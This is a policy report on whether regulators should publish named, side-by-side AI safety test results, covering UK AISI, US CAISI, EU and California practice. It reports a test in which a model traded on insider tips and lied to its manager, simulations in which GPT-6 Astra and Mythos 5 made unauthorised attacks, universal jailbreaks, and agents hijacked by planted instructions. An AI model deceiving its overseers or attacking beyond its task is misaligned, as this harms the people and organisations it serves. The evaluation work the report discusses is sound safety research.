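# Should Regulators Publish Comparative Safety Test Results of Rival AI Developers?

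## What comparative publication means and what AI safety tests measure

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test them for dangerous abilities and for weak protections against misuse. Since 2023, governments have also run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November of that year as the AI Safety Institute, and its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Because these bodies can give the same test to models from competing firms, they can produce comparable results.

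Comparative publication means releasing safety test results for several named developers side by side. Crash-test ratings do this for carmakers, and league tables (published rankings of organisations by measured performance) do it for hospitals. People disagree about whether a public authority should do it for AI developers, and they often confuse it with two related practices.

A developer may publish its own results, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's protections) significantly better than its GPT-5.6 Sol. That doesn't help a customer choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the leading firms' disclosures and found little that could be compared across firms. OpenAI gave figures for o1 both with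 and without protections. Google stated that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models but gave no refusal rate, and Meta summed up its tests of Llama 3.1 for help with weapons of mass destruction in a single sentence. Those models are long superseded, but results are still hard to compare because each firm picks its own tests, settings and level of detail.

The other practice is private reporting to government. Bowen and colleagues want the law to require it, with full results going to approved public bodies and a less detailed minimum going to everyone else. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, likewise distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, what they can tell trusted bodies such as governments, and the detailed findings that a developer needs to fix its model. A government could therefore require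 reports from every major developer, hold a complete comparison of them, and publish none of it.

### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Testers therefore have to remove whatever would stop the model from trying. For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network, switched off the models' cyber safeguards and told them to break in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Members of the public using the same models would encounter the safeguards that AISI switched off.

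A safeguard evaluation tests how well a model and the filters around it refuse or block harmful requests. In July 2026 CAISI reported on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models CAISI used for reference. GLM-5.2 is also open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and modify it. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get round its safeguards, however robust they are.

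A behaviour evaluation tests what a model tends to do unprompted. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes an early example by Apollo Research, in which a model managed a fictional company's share portfolio. The researchers told the model that insider trading was illegal and that the firm was in trouble, then had a "colleague" pass it a tip about a coming merger. Without being asked to do either, the model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied when its manager asked whether it had inside information. Later tests use the same approach to study more dangerous behaviour. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI asked models only to complete a simulated cybersecurity test and counted how often they attacked targets outside it. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

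These labels are not settled. Many researchers use "propensity" for what this report calls behaviour, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats capability and propensity assessments as separate categories. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) classifies jailbreak tests under capability, while a draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as Bowen and colleagues describe it, classified refusals under propensity. So a number labelled only "safety" could come from any of the three kinds of test, and a reader would need to know which before drawing any conclusion from it.

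### Why a higher score can be good or bad

On a test of cyberattack skill, a high score signals danger. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. One of the tests, ExploitBench, takes 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets towards turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3's higher score reflects better engineering, but it also means the model would be more useful to a criminal.

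The agencies' own labels show how easily a capability score could be mistaken for a safety score. The Kimi K3 assessment states that a higher success rate means greater cyber capability, which is neutral and correct. An earlier CAISI table grouped two sets of cyberattack tasks with mathematics, science and software engineering under the heading "higher is better". That heading is reasonable for a table of capabilities, since the skill that finds a hole in a network also helps defenders close it. But a newspaper that reprinted the cyber rows as a safety table would rank the models most capable of cyberattacks as the safest.

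A high refusal rate, by contrast, indicates protection, but only up to a point, because a model that refused every request would score 100% and be useless. Bowen and colleagues therefore want safeguard tests to check that a model stays useful for legitimate work as well as blocking harm.

In behaviour evaluations, whether a high rate is good depends on what the tester counts, so a high rate of honest answers is good but a high rate of unauthorised attacks is bad. Even a low rate of attacks needs careful interpretation, since the model may only lack the skill to carry them out.

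### Why capability and safeguards belong together

Suppose a regulator tests two hypothetical models, Alder and Birch. It measures how many attack tasks each can complete with safeguards off, and what share of harmful requests each refuses with safeguards on.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tasks completed, safeguards off | 70% | 10% |
| Harmful requests refused, safeguards on | 98% | 60% |
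| Successful attacks per 1,000 requests, safeguards working | 14 | 40 |
| Successful attacks per 1,000 requests, safeguards defeated | 700 | 100 |

The first row makes Birch look safer, and the second makes Alder look safer. The third row combines them, assuming for simplicity that refusals fall evenly across easy and hard requests. Alder lets 20 requests in 1,000 through and completes 70% of those, or 14. Birch lets 400 through and completes 10%, or 40. Alder is therefore safer against casual misuse. But if someone finds a reliable jailbreak, or steals the model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work), refusals no longer offer protection and Alder becomes seven times as dangerous as Birch. A regulator that published only one of the first two rows would mislead people.

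Bowen and colleagues apply the same logic to four cases. A model with no dangerous capabilities and strong refusals is probably safe to release in any form. One with no dangerous capabilities and weak refusals may be safe today, but its developer needs better safeguards before building something stronger. A model with dangerous capabilities and strong refusals may be acceptable if the developer keeps the weights secure and lets customers reach the model only through its own servers. One with dangerous capabilities and weak refusals needs stronger safeguards before any release.

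They also tried this on real models, and FAR.AI, the research organisation where they work, summarised the results in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o knew about the same amount of hazardous chemistry, each answering 70–75% of a set of test questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with fewer than 15%. A table of knowledge scores would not have shown this difference. The researchers call this a proof of concept. It is rough because they had no access to versions without safeguards and used harmless-looking questions as a stand-in, and because they chose their cut-off points arbitrarily.

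Both measurements can also understate risk, because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do and cannot try every jailbreak that someone will later invent. Even a good result on either therefore gives only a lower bound on the risk. Neither measurement covers harm that a model causes without a malicious user. For that reason, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for tests of propensity as well as capability, but it acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

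### Who does the testing

A regulator is a public body with legal power to require information or action from developers. A state testing institute is a government body that tests models but needs developers' consent to get early access to them. AISI is the best-known example. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stated that AISI is not a regulator and that the UK lacks, among other things, statutory powers to get access to models, mandatory incident reporting and the power to halt a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe AISI as relying on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

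Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, and testing an open-weight model takes nobody's permission. The developer's consent matters for testing before release, and for testing a closed model with its safeguards off. AISI argues that, in return for this access, state testers bring knowledge of national security risks that others don't have.

The line between institute and regulator may shift. In October 2026 the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

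Private evaluators are companies and non-profits with technical skill but no public powers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, typical of what they publish, reports that the new model's average success rate on one set of simulated attacks was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developers they assess, since they may work for those developers or need their goodwill. Evaluators' role may grow, as California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

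### From silence to a ranking

An authority that holds test results has more choices than publishing everything or nothing. From least to most open, they are roughly these:

- Nothing. The results stay with the tester, the developer and perhaps other parts of government. Secrecy can extend to the rules of testing: the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and kept it from the public, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.
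- Aggregate trends. The public learns how the field is moving but nothing about any one firm. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report draws in this way on research covering more than 30 systems.
- Anonymised results. Each model has its own score but no name. AISI's first published results, which AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced in 2024, took this form.
- Pass or fail. The authority names the model and states whether it crossed a set threshold, without saying by how much.
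- Named scores. In spring 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found its attack skills similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a comparison that reached the press in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.
- A named ranking. The authority puts developers in order, from best to worst. For Alder and Birch it would first have to decide which row of the table to rank them by.

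Only the last three count as comparative publication, and only when they cover more than one developer. A single document can mix these forms. For example, the Kimi K3 assessment gives individual scores for two named Chinese models on a simulated 32-step network attack, but its text gives only a group average, 28.5 steps, for the strongest US models.

### Where the two sides part

Supporters of comparative publication argue that developers will make safer models once customers, investors, insurers and their own staff can see how they compare with rivals. Opponents argue that AI tests are too immature and reveal too much to be published in comparative tables, and that a regulator will learn more and fix more if it shares results only with the developer concerned.

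Much of this disagreement is about facts:

- When authorities published safety scores in other industries, did the products get safer, or did only the scores improve?
- Can a tester compare models from different developers fairly, given how much results depend on settings and on chance?
- Would developers respond by fixing the faults, or by gaming the tests, which means raising a score without a matching improvement in what it should measure?
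- Would those who now give testers early access by choice stop doing so?
- How much would a published result help an attacker looking for the weakest model, or a competitor looking for ideas?

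## What governments publish and withhold today

None of Britain, the United States and the European Union publishes a ranking of AI developers, but two state testing institutes have come close. In 2024 Britain's AISI withheld the names of the models it tested, but it has since published rivals' scores in a single post. America's CAISI reports on Chinese models and includes scores for American ones for comparison. The US government is also building a separate, classified system of tests whose rules it won't release. The European Union can demand access to a developer's model but has no duty to publish what it finds.

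### Britain: from colours to names

AISI (2024) published its first test results in May of that year, covering five models that the public was already using. It called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and kept the same colours across tests so that readers could follow each model. Green completed fewer than 10% of a set of short software tasks, while Purple and Blue completed 20–40%. Green also complied most often with harmful requests, helping with up to 28% of a private set when AISI asked without attempting a jailbreak.

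A business choosing a chatbot that spring would have wanted to know who made Green. AISI gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model but did not tell the public which developer made which model. The missing names mattered less for another finding, because the models performed similarly. When AISI tried basic jailbreaks on four of them, all four complied at least once in five attempts with almost every question.

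Within months, AISI began naming developers, one per report. Its blog lists a November 2024 report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a December 2024 report on OpenAI's o1. AISI tested both models before release with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI.

AISI withheld names again in its next large publication, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which pooled two years of results. AISI wrote that it meant to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers", and some chart lines show only the best score any model had reached by a given date. The summary does compare two models released six months apart, one of which took AISI's experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. AISI didn't name either model there or say whether one company made both. In the UK government's press notice, *Inaugural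 report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, officials wrote that protection "still varies across companies". A customer couldn't tell from either statement which companies were ahead.

By spring 2026, AISI was publishing fully comparative results on the attack skills of rival developers' models. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 passed 48.6%.

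Readers could rank the four models by their ability to carry out attacks, but couldn't compare their safeguards. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its protections, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. Digital Watch describes no comparable test of Anthropic's safeguards.

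The scores also changed quickly. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave new results for The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, where Digital Watch had reported 2 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 and also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10. AISI noted that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. A published comparison can therefore go out of date even when the models in it keep the same names.

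In July 2026, AISI compared named models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* to estimate how long defenders have before the attack skills of the best closed models appear in models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. Across its tests, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A full-length attempt to attack a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight Chinese model. These figures could help buyers choose a model, though some of those buyers might be criminals.

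AISI's best-known result so far covers a single developer. On 1 December 2026, it published its findings on Zero Energy, a simulated network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into. AISI had developed its harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. It gave Zero Energy stronger security than The Last Ones and did not deliberately plant a way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 of its runs. The Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

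All three models in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) come from OpenAI. AISI expects to test other companies' models later. Until it does, the Zero Energy result does not show whether Anthropic's or Google's best model would do the same, or that OpenAI is the most dangerous developer. Future access is also uncertain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

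AISI has also published unflattering findings about how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models behave. In a September 2026 post, it described unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations. In an October post, it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a similar unsanctioned attack in an incident during AISI's own testing. Readers can't use the two posts to decide whose models behave better, because the OpenAI finding came from a designed test that included earlier OpenAI models for comparison, while the Anthropic finding came from an accident.

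### The United States: Chinese models and American yardsticks

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models, which it tested on 19 benchmarks alongside OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In its announcement, CAISI gave the American safety results only as a group, so readers can't use them to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic.

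CAISI's next report, published in December 2025, was about Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, and gave each model its own column. On Cybench, one of two sets of cyber tasks, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and Opus 4 scored 46.9%. On the other, CVE-Bench, Opus 4 scored 66.7% and GPT-5 scored 65.6%. The text focused on Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored lower than GPT-5 on both tests, and did not discuss the gap between the two American models.

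CAISI went further in its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro by giving each model a single number for overall ability as well as separate scores. It calculated this number with a method borrowed from exam marking. GPT-5.5 got 1260, Opus 4.6 got 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 and GPT-5.4 mini got 749. CAISI used the numbers to show that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models, but the same numbers also put OpenAI's best model well ahead of the Anthropic model in the table.

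CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contains the clearest comparison between American rivals. Anthropic makes Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI makes GPT-5.5. These are three of the rows from its results table, with scores in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
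| CTF-Archive Diamond: solving hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

Apart from its GLM-5.2 column, the table is a US government agency's comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI on two measures of attack skill and one of programming. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was far ahead at turning flaws into attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was ahead on the puzzles. CAISI ran the American models with the filters around them switched off to get these figures.

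The same document is much less useful for comparing American safeguards. For those tests, CAISI switched the filters back on and used Opus 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6 and GPT-5.5 as its American models. Mythos Preview, which had the highest ExploitBench score, was not among them, so readers get a capability score for it but no safeguard result. In its written findings on biology, CAISI also treats the American models as one group.

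Later that month, the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 was less specific about which models it used for comparison. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while "the most cyber-capable models" did so in an average of 20. They added that four closed models, which they did not name, had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

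AISI had named Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in its own results for the same simulated network two months earlier, so it is unlikely to have considered such results too sensitive to link to a company. The joint text gives no reason for using averages. They suit its purpose, since a reader can see how far Kimi K3 trails the best American models without knowing which model is which.

### A publisher with a national stake

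The US government presented the DeepSeek results as a national victory. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said the report was "clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The announcement also described CAISI as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

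If a government ran crash tests and announced that its own country's cars had won, a foreign carmaker and a buyer in a third country would both have reason to doubt the results, even if the measurements were good.

There's decent evidence that CAISI's measurements are sound. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't choose the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. Although it found in September 2025 that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, by May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. In July it judged GLM-5.2 probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

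AISI's work also gives some outside support, though it isn't wholly independent because AISI and CAISI work closely together. Both institutes found GLM-5.2 roughly level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, using different sets of tests. But they described the same gap so differently that anyone who read only the headlines could think they had studied different questions. AISI wrote about open and closed models, listed the benefits of open ones and drew lessons for defenders, while CAISI's summaries compared Chinese models with American ones.

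The safety scores would be the hardest for outsiders to check. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run ExploitBench, which is public. But CAISI keeps its hijacking test private, along with its sets of malicious cyber requests and sensitive biology questions. It has good reason to, since developers could train on published questions. But Z.ai therefore has to trust CAISI for much of the least flattering results, even though the agency's parent department has called Chinese models "adversary AI".

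CAISI also chooses what to measure. In its reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, it scored how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party positions, which a buyer could reasonably want to know. But the announcements describe no similar test for any other government's positions, and a tester from a third country might well have included one.

If CAISI compared only American developers, the national stake would mostly disappear. CAISI would still have relationships to protect, because it is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. AISI also has industry ties, having expanded a partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. A developer that came second in a table might cite a rival's partnership as a sign of bias, whether or not it had affected the scores.

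### What Washington keeps classified

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new route for attacks. Part of the order sets up government testing of American models, and the government has chosen to keep this testing secret.

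The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the testing should work. A small group of national security officials builds a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to such a model before they release it to "trusted partners", selected firms that get early access. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models reach it.

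The Federation objects that no technical expert outside this process could catch a mistake. It wants federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, to act as independent assessors. It also wants the government to publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. Neither proposal would make a developer's score public. Hickok (2026) concedes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures on their own.

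The sharper dispute is over the testing rules, which are in an unpublished framework that the White House finalised in August. The framework covers tests of advanced American models' hacking abilities and came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). When CBS News reported on the framework on 10 September, some companies had seen it but the public had not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that these were the big companies, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

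Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. By early September it was suing to enforce the request, as Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's charge that the government was running a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The first release came in mid-September and ran to 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found almost all of it blacked out, as reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

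The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would withhold every one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists among them a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Office cited exemptions for classified material, for information that other laws protect, and for privileged internal discussion. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office refused despite the September agreement.

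This lawsuit is about the rules of testing, so winning it wouldn't give the public any developer's results. But the rules matter for publication too. Without them, if the government announced that one company's model was "covered" and another's wasn't, outsiders couldn't tell how large the difference was or whether the threshold made sense.

The secrecy also seems inconsistent with what CAISI publishes. In July, a month after the order, CAISI included cyber scores for the American models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. A report on a Chinese model is currently the best place to find government figures on American models' attack skills. The classified tests may measure something more sensitive than performance on two public benchmarks, but it's hard to tell without the framework.

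### Europe and California

The European Union has legal powers that the two testing institutes lack. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose model to check that its developer is obeying the Act, if the documents the Office has gathered don't settle the matter. It can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for dangers that the most capable models could pose across the Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the work and request access to the model, including its source code. These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

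As a regulator, the AI Office could in principle run the same tests on every major developer without their consent. But Article 92 doesn't oblige it to publish the results, and Article 78 requires it to respect the confidentiality of information it obtains under the Act. That duty covers trade secrets and source code in particular, as well as the conduct of investigations and matters of public and national security. The Commission does have to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, but the list gives no scores.

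It is less clear whether Article 78 would forbid a comparative table. The article plainly protects a developer's source code, but a refusal rate that the Office's own testers measured on a product already on sale looks much less like a trade secret. Developers would probably still object if the testers had needed compulsory access to measure it, and a cautious official could avoid the dispute by publishing nothing.

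California requires companies to publish safety information themselves. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can cut material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as those concerns allow.

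A Californian can therefore read one such document from each large developer, but the law doesn't require the companies to use the same tests. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From 2027 that office must publish an anonymised and aggregated annual report on them, so the public will learn something about how often these incidents happen, but not at which companies.

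Neither law requires anyone to run the same test on several developers' models and publish the results together, and no AI law elsewhere appears to either. AISI names rival developers when it chooses to. CAISI has instructions to report on Chinese models, but the instructions don't require it to name the American models it uses for comparison, so its next report could give only their average score.

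## The case for publishing named results

The closest thing to a safety league table for AI developers comes from a non-profit, the Future of Life Institute. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), six outside experts graded seven companies on how they manage the risks of their models. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C-. xAI and Meta got Ds, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) failed. The institute wanted to strengthen companies' incentives to develop AI responsibly by making their practices "more visible and comparable".

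The basic case for comparative publication is that a company has more reason to improve if outsiders can see how it compares with its rivals. The institute has no legal power over developers, and it mostly graded their policies and practices. A regulator could instead run the same tests on every company's models and publish the scores.

Few prominent advocates of openness ask regulators to publish comparative results for named developers. Taylor (2026), who helped set up the US government's AI safety work in 2023 and now runs an AI company, comes close. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, he proposes that CAISI publish a tier of model evaluations alongside the classified process, but he doesn't ask it to rank developers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants outside investigators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can,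 but she has scientific investigations in mind rather than scores.

Others would leave more disclosure to developers or government. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would make every frontier developer publish a transparency report, according to Hashim in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pass an independent audit each year, but each company would still report on itself. Bowen and colleagues would give full results only to approved public bodies.

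### Why good companies should publish unprompted

The economic theory behind the case dates from 1981, when Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who know more about a product than their customers do. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

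Suppose three developers, Oak, Pine and Willow, sell models with safety scores of 90, 60 and 30 out of 100. Each company knows its own score and can prove it. Buyers know the three scores, but not which company has which.

If all three stay silent, a buyer can only assume that each has the average score, 60. Oak scored 90, so it publishes. The buyer now knows that the two silent companies scored 60 and 30, and expects 45 from each. Pine scored 60, so it publishes too. Only Willow is left, and it gains nothing by staying silent because the buyer can work out that its score is 30.

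Economists call this unravelling. It works the same way with 30 companies, because the best of the silent ones always gains by separating itself from the rest.

Unravelling also gives companies a reason to improve. Suppose nobody publishes and Pine spends heavily to raise its score from 60 to 80. Even if buyers learned that the average had gone up, they would raise their estimate of every company from 60 to about 67. Pine would pay for the whole improvement, but its rivals would get as much credit for it. If all the scores were public, Pine would get credit for all 20 points.

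But the theory can also be used to argue that regulators don't need to publish. If unravelling worked well, every developer except perhaps the worst would already have published its results, and buyers could work out the rest.

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for the specific model in only 31 cases, or 3.6% (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). The results were available by launch in just nine cases. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

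The count starts before ChatGPT existed and weights minor and flagship releases equally, so it may understate how open these companies are about their most important models. They may also have tested models privately. But 3.6% is still far from what the theory predicts. Some American companies also left gaps in their reporting. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Meta and xAI, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had not reported substantive tests for abilities that could help with large-scale attacks.

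Companies are much readier to publish scores for what their models can do than for how safe they are. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited in Wray's *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards* (2026), found that reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks was sparse compared with reporting on capability. Perhaps buyers reward capability more than safety. Capability claims are also easier for customers to check, since they can try a model on their own work.

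### Where unravelling breaks down

Unravelling works only if buyers can trust developers' claims. If nobody could check scores, Willow could falsely claim a 90, and buyers would have no reason to trust Oak's honest 90 more. Buyers of AI are often in this position. After AISI failed to verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked. A public tester can solve this problem by measuring the scores itself, as long as it can test the version that customers will use. A regulator could demand access to that version, which AISI can only request.

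Companies can also mislead buyers with true claims. Willow might choose an easy test and report a 95, while Oak reports a 90 on a hard one. The main advantage of comparative publication over company reports is that a public tester can give both companies the same test. But the tester still has to find a test that measures safety. Cotra warns that when companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the model to game them.

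When a company says nothing about safety tests, buyers can't easily tell whether it ran any. DeepSeek's documentation for its v3.2 model did not mention any safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* took this as a sign that there had been none, but acknowledged that the company might have run tests and not published the results.

This ambiguity can protect a poor performer. Imagine six companies, two at each of the three safety levels, and suppose that only one in each pair has tested its model. The tested companies at 90 and 60 publish their scores. The tested company at 30 doesn't, and buyers can't distinguish it from the three untested companies, whose true scores are 90, 60 and 30. Buyers therefore expect each of these four companies to score their average, 52.5, so a company that knows its model is bad passes for nearly average. If a public tester tested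 all six and published the results, buyers would know that this company scored 30.

Some buyers won't wonder why a company is silent. If half of all buyers keep assuming that Willow is average, Willow gets an average estimate of 45 by staying silent and only 30 by publishing. If a regulator printed Willow's 30 next to Oak's 90, buyers wouldn't have to draw conclusions from silence. They would still have to read the table and act on it, and the best evidence on whether they do comes from ratings of cars and hospitals.

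Publishing named results does least to prevent harm to people other than the developers' customers. A company may lose money or data if an attacker hijacks an AI agent it uses, so it has a reason to choose a model that resists hijacking. But a customer may lose nothing if the model they bought helps a criminal attack somebody else.

Suppose Oak's model costs a firm $50,000 a year more than Willow's. Oak's better safeguards save the firm $10,000 a year in expected losses, and save strangers $1 million. A well-informed firm that considers only its own costs will still buy from Willow. Some customers might even prefer Willow's model because it refuses fewer requests. Publishing the scores doesn't change these sums. A law that made Willow pay for the harm could, and so could a minimum safety standard. Published scores might help legislators see the need for either, but the safety gains would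 then come from legislation rather than from customers' choices.

### Who would put pressure on developers

Market discipline works only if some leading models are safer than others, because otherwise customers have no safer model to switch to. The models in AISI's 2024 jailbreak tests were similarly weak, but more recent evidence suggests that the differences can be large. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a private comparison that found big differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

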